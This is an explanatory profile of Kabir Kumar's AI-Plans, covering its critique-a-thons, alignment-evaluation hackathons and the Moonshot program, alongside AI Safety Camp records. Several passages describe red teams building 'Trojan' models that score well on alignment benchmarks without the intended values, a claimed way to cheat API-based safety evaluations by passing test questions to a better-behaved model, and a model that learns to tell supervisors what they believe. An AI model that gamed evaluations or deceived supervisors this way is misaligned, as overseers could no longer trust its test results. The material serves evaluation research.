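# Kabir Kumar, AI-Plans and AI Safety Camp

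## What AI Safety Camp's records show about Kumar

Kabir Kumar founded AI-Plans, an organisation and website that collects proposals for making AI systems safe and invites the public to find fault with them. He works in AI alignment, the attempt to get AI systems to pursue the goals and values that people intend. He is mainly an organiser who finds people with relevant skills, gives them a problem and a deadline, and runs the event or programme in which they work on it.

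AI-Plans is named after alignment plans, proposals for making AI systems pursue their intended goals and values. Critics submit ways a plan could fail, which AI-Plans calls vulnerabilities. Kumar wants the site to become a peer-review platform for alignment research. He says he has read more than 120 plans and that the vast majority do not even try to solve what he considers the hard part, giving a model values that still hold once it is far more capable. AI-Plans also runs critique-a-thons (timed events for criticising plans), hackathons on testing AI models, and a longer research programme, the Moonshot Alignment Program. Kumar's accounts of its priorities differ. In one, AI-Plans is an alignment research lab with two in-house teams, one comparing training methods meant to give a model its values and the other looking for ways to cheat safety tests. In another, its main work is courses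 that help corporate lawyers sue AI companies and negotiate better contracts with them, and alignment research is a much lower priority.

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a separate programme with its own organisers. It runs online and part-time for about three months. Participants work in teams on AI safety projects, each proposed by a research lead who picks the team and guides the work.

Kumar is not listed as a research lead for any project at the 9th, 10th or 11th camps (2024, 2025 and 2026). He is also not on any of the teams that reported results from the 10th camp, and no other known source credits him with a camp project. He very probably did not lead a project at those three camps. These records do not cover the 8th camp, in 2023, or a 12th camp, so they cannot rule out that he led a project at another camp.

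### The research lead's job

AI Safety Camp has used two titles for the same role. When it invited proposals for its 2025 edition, it asked for a "Research Lead". A year later it asked for a "Project Lead" and described the same duties in almost the same words.

To apply as a research lead, a person needs an idea for an AI safety project and some research experience. In the proposal, applicants give the team size they want (normally three to five people, including the lead), their relevant background, and the hours per week they will work. If the organisers accept the idea, they help the lead develop it into a plan that suits the camp. A place on the camp's list therefore means that the lead passed a round of selection before any team formed.

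The camp then publishes the plans together and opens applications for team members, whom each project's lead chooses. For the 2024 edition, applications closed on 1 December 2023 and interviews ran from 1 to 22 December. AI Safety Camp advised applicants that year to write with the lead of their favourite project in mind, because the leads would review applications themselves and the organisers would help only if a project drew an overwhelming number.

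The lead guides the project from January to April. In 2024, team members had to be free for a weekly call and five hours of work a week. At that rate, a team of four works only about 260 hours over three months, or six to seven weeks of full-time work for one person, so it matters a good deal whether the lead has picked a question of the right size.

Afterwards the teams publish what they have. AI Safety Camp reported that the 10th camp's results included papers, community resources, grants for follow-up research and members moving into full-time AI safety work. The projects varied widely. One team measured how closely language models follow Bayes' theorem when they revise their credences, and found that larger and more capable models followed it more closely. Another made short videos about AI companies and handed out flyers in San Francisco, several days a week for three months.

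Kumar has done much of a camp lead's work at AI-Plans, where he has set research questions, reviewed applications and followed teams' progress. This makes him a plausible candidate for the role. But the AI-Plans events were not camp projects. They had a similar format but their own organisers, applicants and publicity.

### The lists, edition by edition

The record for the 9th camp, Nicky Pochinkov's *AISC 2024* (2023), summarizes all 29 proposals and does not include Kumar among the leads. Pochinkov, who was leading one of the projects, warned that the summaries lost detail and that most of the leads had not yet reviewed them. That is a reason for caution about what a project required, but it gives little reason to doubt who led it.

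Someone with Kumar's interests could have proposed a project to the camp and had a fair hearing. Linda Linsefors led a project to organise the next Virtual AI Safety Unconference, an online event that she had designed and already run a few times. She wanted two people to take it over, and offered to teach them while they did all the work. The 2026 list includes a project even closer to AI-Plans, a writers' circle led by Remmelt Ellen for drafting careful critiques of AI firms that skip over safety failures. So Kumar's absence is not due to a rule that camp projects must be laboratory research.

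The 10th camp has the fullest record, because there is a list from before the camp and a report from after it. When AI Safety Camp opened team applications for 2025, it listed 32 projects, two of which still needed a lead to go ahead. One was a white paper on a global pause for AI training runs above the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The other was a video campaign for the activist group Stop AI, with a target of a million viewers a week. Anyone who later stepped in to lead either project would be missing from the list.

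The later report shows that both projects ran. It lists Joep Meindertsma first on the white-paper team and Finn van der Velde first on the Stop AI team. AI Safety Camp explains that the first person listed is usually the lead, though Ellen, whom the report marks as a project lead, is third on his team. Kumar can't be a similar exception, because he is not on any of the report's 27 teams.

The list that the camp published before it started covered nearly all the projects that teams later reported. Six of the 32 listed projects have no counterpart among the reported teams, and one reported team matches nothing on the list. That team, with Shivam Raval as its first member, tested whether simple classifiers reading a language model's internal activity could detect deception. Its project was either added late or had changed too much to recognise.

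AI Safety Camp lists 27 projects for its 11th camp and presents the list as complete. Kumar leads none of them. For the 9th and 11th camps, the only evidence is the opening list, with no report on the finished teams, so projects added later could be missing. If the 10th camp is typical, perhaps one project is missing per camp, and there is no particular reason to think it would be Kumar's.

At least seven of the leads on the 2026 list had been ordinary team members the year before, including Sean Herrington, who had worked on a theory of language models as simulators, and Ihor Kendiukhov, who had been on the Bayes team. Kumar was not on a 2025 team, so he had not taken that route either. This is weak evidence, because many leads come from outside.

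The three lists are weak evidence about 2023. Only six of the 30 projects that had a lead when the 2025 list came out were led by someone who had also led a project in the 2024 list. Most people who lead a camp project do not lead another the following year, so someone who led one in 2023 could easily be missing from every later list. Kumar's public descriptions of his work are somewhat better evidence. In appeals for funding and collaborators, he talks about AI-Plans' hackathons, its research teams and the plans he has read, but does not mention leading a camp project. Many of the people he was addressing know the camp, so it would have been an obvious thing to include. He is therefore unlikely to have led an earlier project, but the teams of the 8th camp would be the place to check.

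### Two points of contact

The first is a 2024 project, "Evaluating alignment evaluations", on a subject very close to Kumar's. Maxime Riché, not Kumar, led it. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as intended, rather than what it is able to do. Developers use such tests to find out, for example, whether a language model writes harmful content, has dangerous preferences or obeys malicious requests.

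Researchers had by then published or suggested several ways of testing for this, which may not all measure the same thing. A tester can ask a model to report its preferences, or infer them from its answers to other questions, from how it plays games, or from its internal states. A tester can also check how well its behaviour holds up under pressure in a particular direction. A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so a developer who ran only the first would get the wrong impression. According to Pochinkov, Riché's team was to review and compare the existing methods and assess how useful they were. Finding better methods or improving the old ones was optional. Riché wanted two to four people who could read Python code, had data science skills and had used language models enough to be familiar with how they tend to behave.

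Kumar asks much the same question at AI-Plans, whose hackathons have participants build alignment evaluations and try to break them. The shared subject could explain why somebody would attach his name to Riché's project, but it is poor evidence of any connection between the two men, because many people in the field were worrying about the same thing. In the 10th camp's list, Jan Batzner proposed to review the existing tests for sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear) and to design new ones. In the 11th, Martin Leitgab proposed to measure language models' preferences and rank them by priority, concentrating on those that matter for existential risk. None of the three projects has any visible link to Kumar beyond its topic.

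The other possible link is that a member of a 2025 camp team under Roland Pihlakas and an adviser in an AI-Plans programme are both called Lenz Dagohoy. The name is unusual enough to suggest they are the same person, but nothing in the camp's records confirms this or connects the team with AI-Plans.

Pihlakas had offered three possible projects and said he would run whichever attracted the most interest. The first was to plan, and perhaps build, new test environments based on universal human values. The second was to work out when a safe agent should balance its goals and avoid risk, and when it should be more selective. The third was to build agents that seek out side effects beyond the area where they normally operate. The finished project, "Universal Human Values and Proactive AI Safety", mostly followed the first. Dagohoy worked on it with Pihlakas, Chad Burghardt and Sophia March, and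 the report lists Dagohoy and Burghardt as equal contributors.

The team wanted to know whether an AI agent can stay aligned over a long period while it deals with human values that affect one another. They first listed values from philosophy, sociology and psychology that recur across cultures, then picked out four properties that make such values awkward for an agent built to maximise a single score. People have several values at once. The values are non-fungible, so a surplus of one does not make up for a shortage of another. They are homeostatic, meaning each has a healthy range and too much can be as bad as too little. They are also hierarchical, meaning some matter more than others.

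In the first experiment, the team wrote a rule-based simulation of two people with identical values, utility functions (the formulas that score how well each is doing) and starting conditions. An assistant could support only one of them at a time, and chance decided who got help when. On average, each person had an equal probability of support. Even so, one stabilised early, while the other's core values became unstable and the character collapsed. AI Safety Camp reports the team's tentative reading that outcomes may depend on the order of events as well as the total amount of help, so a small mistake in timing could do lasting damage. The team acknowledged that it needed more trials. This is a serious limitation, because two random sequences with the same average will still differ, and a few runs cannot show how often the difference ends in collapse.

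The second experiment used a story instead of fixed rules. A language model and a game master ran a workplace scenario in which an assistant had to trade off people's trust, vitality and achievement as decisions came up, under constraints it could not predict. The conflicts between values were more realistic, but the team had less control than in the simulation. They planned to combine the two approaches in later tests.

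If the camp member and the AI-Plans adviser are the same person, Dagohoy would be the link. That would not make Kumar a member of Pihlakas's team, let alone its leader.

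## The critique-a-thons: judging alignment plans by argument

In August 2023 Kumar ran the first critique-a-thon online over ten days. He set the problem and the timetable, much as a research lead does at AI Safety Camp, but participants chose which plans to critique and competed for prizes. He asked for the prize money on Manifund, a website where people propose charitable projects and donors fund them.

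The timetable that AI-Plans posted there began with two days on a shared list of ways an alignment plan could go wrong. Over the next two days, each participant picked a few plans and matched each with up to five vulnerabilities. For every match, they had to point to evidence in the plan and give a percentage confidence that the vulnerability applied. From 5 to 8 August they argued in pairs, one person defending the suggested vulnerabilities and the other questioning them. They swapped sides on the 6th and changed partners on the 8th. They spent the last two days checking each other's reasoning for bad logic, doubtful assumptions and missing evidence, and a week of judging followed.

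AI-Plans set five criteria for the judges. A critique had to represent the plan correctly, identify a specific problem, explain it with little jargon, back it with logic and evidence, and raise something new. AI-Plans says a donor called AI Safety Strategy provided the $500 prize fund. The top three critiques won $200, $125 and $75, and two honourable mentions won $50 each. The judges included Kumar, members of his team and Peter S. Park, a postdoctoral researcher in Max Tegmark's lab at MIT. Kumar counted ten participants within hours of announcing the event, and later counted 20.

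Participants submitted more than 40 critiques and refined 11 of them into final versions. Kumar was still asking for people to assess those 11 after the contest had ended (*Looking for judges for critiques of Alignment Plans*). The contest also produced the shared list, which AI-Plans calls the Broad List of Vulnerabilities. Kumar reported that several people found it useful and were surprised nobody had made one before. For the next event, AI-Plans asked participants to improve the list and write a matching list of strengths, and suggested six readings for ideas. Five were posts on LessWrong or its sister site, the Alignment Forum, so the lists probably lean towards the worries of a fairly small circle of writers.

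### One plan, taken through the steps

The clearest published example is a critique of Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's 2023 paper *Provably safe systems*. A participant with the username Alvin wrote it for the December 2023 event, where participants had a shorter timetable and were not asked for confidence percentages. AI-Plans' *Review of Alignment Plan Critiques* includes the full text and the judges' scores.

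Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful AI systems to operate only under mathematical proof that they meet written safety requirements. Alvin argued that such a proof does not guarantee safety in the real world, because it is about a simplified model that can leave out the thing that goes wrong. He cited Rowhammer, an attack on computer memory, as evidence. A program that repeatedly reads one row of memory cells can cause electrical interference that changes the data in the next row, even if someone has correctly proved that the program never writes to that row. Alvin added that a superintelligent system might deliberately exploit whatever estimates the proof relied on.

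The August rules would have required a confidence figure here. Purely as an illustration, suppose Alvin had put 80% on it.

The case against is that a proof holds as long as its assumptions do, and those rarely fail. Developers could also restrict an AI to settings where they can guarantee the assumptions, for instance by keeping it inside a controlled computer environment and not giving it a robot body. Alvin replied that rare failures still matter if there is only one chance to get things right. A proof covering a long series of actions in a complicated environment would also be enormously long, and shortening it would mean adding more assumptions. Yet Alvin conceded that methods based on observation can miss events nobody has seen before, and ended by suggesting that people aim for proofs of "sufficient safety" instead of complete safety, without specifying how much safety would be sufficient.

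Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who headed the AI unit at EffiSciences, gave the critique 8.5 out of 10 for accuracy and 8 for communication. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave it 0. Park declined to score it because Tegmark was his mentor.

Soares thought Alvin had criticized the wrong part of the plan. In his view, no statement about a capable AI program would convince us that the program was safe, even if someone proved the statement. Alvin worries that the proof may not match the world, but if Soares is right that nobody knows what to prove, even a perfect match wouldn't help. I don't think Soares's 0 means that Alvin misdescribed the paper, although "accuracy" had meant describing the paper correctly in the August rules.

 

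### September and December

The second critique-a-thon ran from 17 to 27 September 2023 with a $1,000 prize fund. It kept the percentages, side-swapping and change of partners, but participants now argued over a plan's strengths as well as its vulnerabilities. AI-Plans received more than 70 submissions and removed the writers' names before judging. In its announcements, AI-Plans pointed later entrants to winning critiques from August and September, but did not name the winners.

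Kumar's notice, *AI-Plans.com Critique-a-thon September 2023*, lists Park, Segerie and Linda Linsefors as the three judges. Linsefors co-founded AI Safety Camp and was also an adviser to AI-Plans. Kumar wrote that summer that he had been helping out at VAISU, an online unconference that she later tried to hand over to new organisers through a camp project. His link to Linsefors is his clearest known connection to the camp, and it did not involve leading a project there.

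AI-Plans' *Critique-a-Thon of AI Alignment Plans* set out two stages for the third event, on 16 to 18 December. Participants first added critiques to the website, with $200 in prizes for those who added the most, not counting critiques that other users had voted below zero. Pairs then debated a critique for a day, swapped sides and wrote up the result, for prizes of $400, $250 and $150. A private donor funded the September and December prizes.

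The published results contain 15 critiques of eight papers and proposals, written by ten people. AI-Plans wrote in January 2024 that participation had kept increasing. Kumar had counted 20 participants in August, so that claim is hard to reconcile with the ten people in the published results, unless many others joined only the first stage or never finished a write-up. A past participant, encouraging others to enter in December, described engagement in the earlier events as very low.

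Lorenzo Venieri won with an average score of 7.5 for his critique of a DeepMind paper on training language models from human preferences. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people like, and the language model is then trained to get high scores from the reward model. The paper's method, IPO, trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Venieri argued that this could stop a model from fitting the comparisons too closely and drifting too far from its original behaviour. He also argued that it would not fix unrepresentative human feedback, and that it could make the learned preferences harder to inspect because there would be no separate reward model. One judge, an anonymous researcher at a major lab, thought the critique useful but said it contained several false or ungrounded claims.

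NicholasKees and janus came second with 6.9, for a critique of their own proposal, *Cyborgism*. Momom2 and AIPanic came third with 6.286, for a critique of an OpenAI paper on using weak models to supervise strong ones. AI-Plans called this the third-highest average, but by its own figures, two critiques by Alvin of another DeepMind paper had scored 6.7 and 6.4.

The averages are a poor guide to quality because few critiques had the same set of judges, and most judges gave separate marks for accuracy and communication while Soares gave a single mark. His mark made up a ninth of Venieri's average and a third of the average for Alvin's critique of *Provably safe systems*. Without Soares's marks, Alvin's critique would have had the highest average, 8.25, but from only one judge. Soares gave no critique more than 5. His usual complaint was that the critics hardly discussed whether a plan would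 help with AI systems capable of killing everyone.

### What swapping sides and stating confidence add

AI-Plans included the swap so that someone facing a better-informed opponent could borrow the opponent's points the next day and see how people answer them. That should help newcomers, and it makes the strongest reply harder to ignore. Alvin's critique is better for including the controlled-environment reply, which narrows the problem to systems that act in the open world.

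The swap doesn't help much when the question is badly chosen, though. Both partners argue over whether a given vulnerability is real, and neither has to ask whether a different one matters more, so Soares's objection to *Provably safe systems* could easily never come up.

A mistake in an argument can also go unchallenged. A participant called TheAntithesis criticised a DeepMind method that trains a model towards a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The participant wrote that some games have no equilibrium and gave Hawk-Dove as an example. Hawk-Dove, in which two animals each choose whether to fight over food, has three. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one if players may choose at random. Neither of the two judges who scored the critique mentioned the error, which somebody who knew the theorem could have caught without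 an experiment.

Stated confidence helps in a smaller way. A debating partner can see which claims the critic holds most firmly, and a drop from 80% to 50% after the debate would show that the arguments had swayed the critic. Normally one could also check whether about four in five of the claims a person marks at 80% turn out true. Most of the claims here can't be checked yet, because nobody has built the systems that the plans are for.

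Some December critics instead rated how important a criticism would be if it were true. Venieri gave 90 out of 100 to the worry that Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a method in which a model judges answers against written principles, may rely on principles that are too vague. Readers need this rating as well as the probability that a flaw is present, because the probability doesn't show whether the flaw would be trivial or fatal.

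### Can anyone judge an untested plan?

Kumar met this objection early. In a comment on AI-Plans' *Ranked, contributable compendium of alignment plans*, he wrote that almost every alignment researcher he had talked to about the site had responded well, apart from two sceptics. As he summarised their views, either alignment is impossible or nobody can really judge a plan because we can't test it. He called these points very important and said he was looking into them seriously.

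That acknowledges the problem more than it answers it. *AI-Plans.com a contributable compendium*, the post introducing the site, begins to answer it by suggesting that judging a criticism might be less complicated than judging a plan, which it concedes is hard. The December scores count against this. Expert judges gave the same short critique 8.5 and 0, and they disagreed about what a good criticism would be about.

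Still, the sceptics' objection goes too far, because a reader can reject a plan without running it if the plan contradicts itself, depends on a false theorem or never addresses the danger it is meant to prevent. But a reader can't show by argument that a plan works, since it may survive ten days of criticism and still have a flaw that none of 20 people noticed.

Argument also can't settle disputes about how trained models behave. In the OpenAI paper that Momom2 and AIPanic criticised, researchers trained a strong model on answers from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. Another participant, Tetraspace, argued that the strong model might learn to say what its supervisor would believe instead of what is true. Training would not separate these two habits, because they produce the same answer on any question the supervisor can judge correctly.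 The anonymous judge discussed the same worry in comments on Momom2 and AIPanic's critique, but noted that the strong model in the experiments had not simply copied the weak model's errors, and counted this as substantial evidence against the worry. Side-swapping could not have produced that evidence. However, it comes from models that people could check, and Tetraspace's worry is mostly about models that people can't check.

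So testing doesn't fully meet the sceptics' demand either. Kumar, who posts on LessWrong as Iknownothing, has made a related point there, distinguishing a model whose output looks like an aligned AI's from one where people understand what its values are and how it acquired them.

Ruby, a LessWrong commenter who had considered building something similar, argued that outsiders may not know enough to criticise a plan usefully, since some plans make sense only after hours of conversation with their authors. Kumar replied that such a plan has a vulnerability in its communication, and that a serious plan should make clear what it is and how it is supposed to work. He has a point about plans on which many lives might depend. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from the website accompanying a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, similarly complains that many alignment "plans" are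 too vague to criticise specifically. Kumar's reply works less well for unfinished research. Ruby also warned that much alignment work is narrower than a plan. Venieri's winning critique supports this, since it was about a training method, which nobody needs to regard as a complete answer to alignment.

It is unclear whether the critiques changed any researcher's work. Kumar said that Tom Everitt of DeepMind, Dan Hendrycks, Stuart Russell and Roman Yampolskiy were interested in the site and that other researchers had found useful papers there. He said this while raising money, and it doesn't show that anyone revised a plan. Austin Chen, who reviewed projects for Manifund, at first declined to fund the site because he doubted many people would use it, but by January 2024 he thought it had made good progress. Greg Colbourn supported the site because he thought it showed that there were basically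 no viable alignment plans, and therefore that AI development should pause.

AI-Plans has since put more weight on experiments. AISTR's *Newsletter 12* advertised a week-long AI-Plans hackathon on alignment evaluations, explaining that it is very unclear how well proposed methods of giving AIs values work.

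## The evaluations hackathon and the Moonshot Alignment Program

AI-Plans held its first AI Alignment Evals Hackathon from 25 January to 2 February 2025. The announcement, *Join the AI Alignment Evals Hackathon*, asked participants for benchmarks (standard tests that give a model a score) that would show how far the field is from solving alignment. Developers can train a model to make fewer errors on examples of good behaviour, but they can't tell from this whether it has picked up the values behind the examples or is only imitating them. An imitator might act differently once it has more power.

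Anyone with basic Python and a rough idea of how neural networks learn could join. AI-Plans promised participants ten versions of one base model that differed in their post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour. One of the methods was IPO, which Venieri had criticised in the December 2023 critique-a-thon. Because the versions shared a base, any difference in their scores would probably come from the post-training, so a team could begin to test Venieri's criticism, which had rested on argument alone.

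Blue teams built or improved benchmarks. Red teams tried to produce models that scored highly on a benchmark but lacked the values it was meant to test for. A second announcement, *Making progress bars for Alignment*, called these models Trojans. A red team needed some other way to show that its model was bad, but the hackathon existed because good tests were scarce. Kumar anticipated this problem in notes on judging, where he wrote that someone would have to decide whether a red team had really deceived a benchmark or had "somehow done alignment". He wanted judges with a strong background in deep learning and ideally several influential papers. AI-Plans advertised for judges, but no list of the January judges or winners is known.

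### Capability and alignment

AI-Plans separated what a model can do from whether it acts on the intended values when it can, a distinction that many safety tests don't make.

Suppose a test has 100 factual questions and the safety score is the number of true answers. An older model can answer 60 correctly, does so on 57, and gets the rest wrong. A newer model can answer 90 correctly but does so on only 72, because on the other 18 it tells users what they want to hear. The score rises from 57 to 72, but the share of truthful answers to questions the model could answer falls from 95% to 80%. A developer who reported the higher score as progress on honesty would be presenting a decline as an improvement.

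One remedy is to test each model's knowledge separately and score it only on questions it can answer. This fails if a model hides what it knows. A score that rises with capability can still be useful, since a model that gets a drug dose wrong out of ignorance may do as much harm as one that lies. But such a score is weak evidence about the model's values. AI-Plans' announcement linked to a paper on "safety washing", which means presenting general gains in capability as progress on safety.

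The benchmarks that AI-Plans recommended are now mainly of historical interest. TruthfulQA tests whether a model answers questions truthfully, and MACHIAVELLI has it play 134 choose-your-own-adventure games about social decisions. AI-Plans also recommended DecodingTrust, which tests the trustworthiness of GPT models, RuLES, which tests rule-following, and SALAD-Bench, which tests safety under attack. Developers have had years to train on these public tests, so a high score would reveal little about a frontier model in December 2026. AI-Plans already had doubts in January 2025, when *Making progress bars for Alignment* said that none of the benchmarks it discussed really measured whether values would survive as models grew more capable. Only SALAD-Bench measured robustness, and only against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

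### What the hackathons produced

The best-documented result from January is *BioBlue* (2025), by Roland Pihlakas and Sruthi Susan Kuriakose, who did most of the research during the hackathon. Pihlakas was also leading a camp project at around the same time. *BioBlue* examines whether language models behave like runaway optimisers, systems that push one measure ever higher at the expense of everything else.

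Pihlakas and Kuriakose put models in simple simulations and had them reply with numbers at each step. In one, the model harvests potatoes from a stock that regrows faster when more is left. In another, it eats to keep a bodily measure near a target while random changes disturb it, and a harder version has several such measures. In the last, it divides up to ten units of harvest per step among objectives, and each objective gives less reward per unit as its total grows, so balancing them earns more. For example, if the reward for each of two objectives is the square root of its total, putting 100 units into one earns 10, while putting 50 into each earns about 14.1. They ran this simulation with and without a sentence telling the model that balance was beneficial.

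The models often behaved sensibly for many steps and clearly understood the task before they drifted. Some ignored their targets or put everything into one objective, and some began to oscillate in patterns that imitated their own earlier answers.

It isn't clear whether this is a failure of capability or of alignment. The models could do the task for a while, so they didn't simply lack the knowledge, but balancing several goals over a long run is also a skill. Pihlakas and Kuriakose argue that the models had not just lost context or become incoherent, because the failures systematically resembled runaway optimisation. Their argument is reasonable, but the instructions told the models to "optimise for the best rewards", which may have encouraged this behaviour.

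Kumar is not an author of the paper or of an earlier write-up by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*. A follow-up post, *Black box interpretability methodology blueprint*, thanks him and several others for discussions that led to its ideas. In his publicity, Kumar describes the result as a team finding that language models "are maximizers". The paper supports the narrower claim that the models tested often drifted towards maximising in very simple long-running tasks.

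Kumar also says that a team found a way to cheat every safety evaluation that relies on an API, the connection through which a tester sends questions to a model on someone else's computers. Some version of this claim is plausible, because whoever runs those computers could spot the test questions and pass them to a better-behaved model. However, no known paper shows that every such evaluation can be cheated.

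A second hackathon ran from 26 April to 3 May 2025. Its page, AI-Plans' *AI Alignment Evals Hackathon*, lists 159 attendees, which is probably closer to the number who signed up than the number who finished a project. There were three $50 prizes: one for the red team with the most high-scoring but unaligned results, one for the best benchmark by peer review, and one for the benchmark that caught the most red-team attempts.

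*Directly Try Solving Alignment for 5 weeks*, Kumar's July 2025 announcement of his next programme, includes participants' testimonials. Martin Leitgab wrote that his team had turned its April project into a paper accepted at a workshop at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. James Hindmarch, a guest judge who ran the training programme ARENA, was surprised by the quality of the work. Kumar chose which testimonials to print, but an accepted paper is a solid result for a project that began in a one-week event.

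Leitgab later proposed the 2026 camp project on measuring models' preferences. The project's only link to Kumar beyond its topic is that Leitgab, its lead, had attended one of Kumar's events. Nothing suggests that Kumar worked on it.

### The plan for Moonshot

The Moonshot Alignment Program was much closer in form to AI Safety Camp. Kumar planned it for 2 August to 6 September 2025, with teams of three to five people each giving at least ten hours a week. They would look for ways to set a model's values that would still work at superhuman levels of capability. The program had five tracks. Four covered mathematical theories of agents, putting those theories into practice, the neuroscience of how the brain encodes values, and improving preference-training methods such as IPO. The fifth was open to other ideas.

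Applicants first sent a CV and their estimate of the probability that they could commit the hours. They then took a timed test of 15 multiple-choice questions on their chosen tracks. Those who passed would form teams and submit proposals, and AI-Plans would assess both each team's idea and how well the team improved it after feedback.

*How is the program structured* described the schedule week by week. Teams would review earlier attempts in the first week, build and test a method in the second and third, try to break it in the fourth, and write it up in the fifth. On the last day, they would present posters online to senior researchers, who would vote for the best, and a job fair would follow. Participants could attend free. Outsiders would pay €10, and companies would pay €200 for a booth or €2,000 for a 15-minute talk.

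The main mentors were Abram Demski, who studies how an agent could trust the successors it builds, and Cole Wyeth, a PhD researcher working on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. *Announcing the Moonshot Alignment Program* also lists Péter Trócsányi and Leonard Piff as mentors, while Kumar's post calls them research assistants. The program's advisers' page lists Kumar as "Organizer & Advisor".

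Kumar didn't want the number of mentors to limit the number of teams, so AI-Plans would write research guides based on interviews with experienced researchers. The organisers' working notes, *Sponsorships*, record some of these interviews, and two of them suggest that five weeks is too short for the programme. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, said progress would take at least four months. Wyeth said one of his papers had taken a quarter of his time over a year and could not have been done in three months, because he had needed to leave ideas alone and come back to them. Moonshot asked for about 50 hours per person, not far below the 65 or so that the 2024 camp required, but the camp spread its hours over three months, which suits theoretical work better.

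### What Kumar delivered

Moonshot attracted 298 sign-ups and had some good talks, by Kumar's account, but started two weeks late. He wrote that he had run it "extremely badly" because he was disorganised. The research guides weren't ready in time, and he suggested that he had wasted some of the mentors' time with vague arrangements.

Much of the delay came from a promise of personal feedback to the first 300 applicants. Even at ten minutes each, that is about 50 hours of work. Kumar had expected to delegate it, but found that nobody else available had the right mix of technical knowledge, communication skills and free time. A colleague built software for ranking the applicants, and the team spent several days fixing it before Kumar concluded that working by hand was faster. For the next programme, he planned to promise feedback to far fewer people and allow at least three months for preparation.

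He said the January hackathon had been disorganised too, and that its lessons had made the April one go really well. So he may well be able to fix these problems. But there are no known posters, prize-winning projects or papers from Moonshot, and it is unclear whether the poster day took place. The plan, though detailed, isn't enough to judge the program's research output.

### How his role differed from a camp lead's

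The working notes also include what Norman Hsia told the organisers about his time at AI Safety Camp, where Demski was his camp lead. Demski drew up a reading list before the camp started, then met every week with the group and again with Hsia alone. Hsia made himself write a page before each of their meetings. When another team member found a flaw in an assumption of Demski's theory, they worked out a new version over several exchanges, during which Demski found a logical gap.

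Kumar's documented work on Moonshot was choosing the tracks, interviewing researchers, recruiting applicants and mentors, reviewing applications and managing 11 volunteers, a count that may include him. AI-Plans expected teams to coordinate on their own, with help from mentors when available. As an adviser, Kumar may have given some teams close help, but no record shows him taking one team through a single research question as Demski did. His job was in some ways larger than a camp lead's, and more like that of the people who run the camp.

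### Research teams and the crosscoder course

Kumar's role in AI-Plans' own research teams is closer to that of a lead. According to the Moonshot advisers' page, he leads these teams, and one member, Jitesh Souza, looks for weaknesses in existing safety evaluations. When Kumar spoke at the first meeting of AI Safety London, the organisers said he had led teams on post-training, evaluations and mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

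In the plan Kumar has described, people attack alignment evaluations until only those that are hard to cheat remain. They then use these to compare post-training methods on otherwise identical versions of the open model Qwen. Theorists try to explain why some methods do better and predict which new ones will work. A commenter objected that a superintelligent system would find loopholes that human attackers had missed. Kumar agreed, and said that the plan was ultimately a tool for getting useful theory done faster. That is a large concession, because it means that even his best evaluations could not certify the systems that worry him most.

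The advisers' page also credits him with co-writing a course, *How to Train a Cross Coder for Model Diffing*. No page for the course itself is known, though both hackathons offered training in the subject. A crosscoder compares the internal workings of two models. Researchers give both models the same text and record their internal activity. In the version that Anthropic's researchers describe in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the two records are used to train a single sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild the activity from a few features at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable idea. The models share the features, but each has its own weights for them. If a feature has strong weights in the post-trained model and weights near zero in the base model, post-training probably added it.

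A blue team might find a new feature that is active whenever the model refuses a harmful request. That would be some evidence that post-training had changed more than the wording of its answers. But the model might only have learned to recognise such requests, so the team couldn't conclude that it cared about avoiding harm. The hackathon teams' ten models shared a base, which made them easier to compare than models with different architectures, a problem Anthropic has since worked on.

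### The turn to legal courses

Kumar had also been running events on AI and the law. His July 2025 announcement of Moonshot includes a testimonial about an AI Law-a-thon he had hosted, and he later advertised another for 25 and 26 October. It would pair lawyers with AI safety researchers to work out what could go wrong for companies that buy AI services. He argued that OpenAI's enterprise contracts pass almost all the liability to the customer, and that lawyers who understood the risks could negotiate better terms or prepare a countersuit. AI companies that had to accept more liability would then, in his view, need to spend more on safety. One commenter replied that safety researchers mostly worry about human extinction, where legal liability hardly makes sense. That is a fair point about extinction, but a contract could still make a company pay for smaller failures that come first.

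In a later appeal for a co-founder, Kumar put AI-Plans' courses for enterprise lawyers ahead of alignment research, which he called "a much lower priority atm". He hoped the courses would make it harder for AI companies to raise money and fund training runs. They might also lead those companies' customers to keep better internal logs, which could reveal early signs of danger.

The date of the appeal is uncertain, but it probably came after the October event, because the advertisement for that event doesn't mention courses and the appeal treats them as AI-Plans' main business. Kumar also said he would drop the plan if a co-founder convinced him of a better one. No later statement is known to confirm or reverse the change, so it may no longer apply in December 2026.
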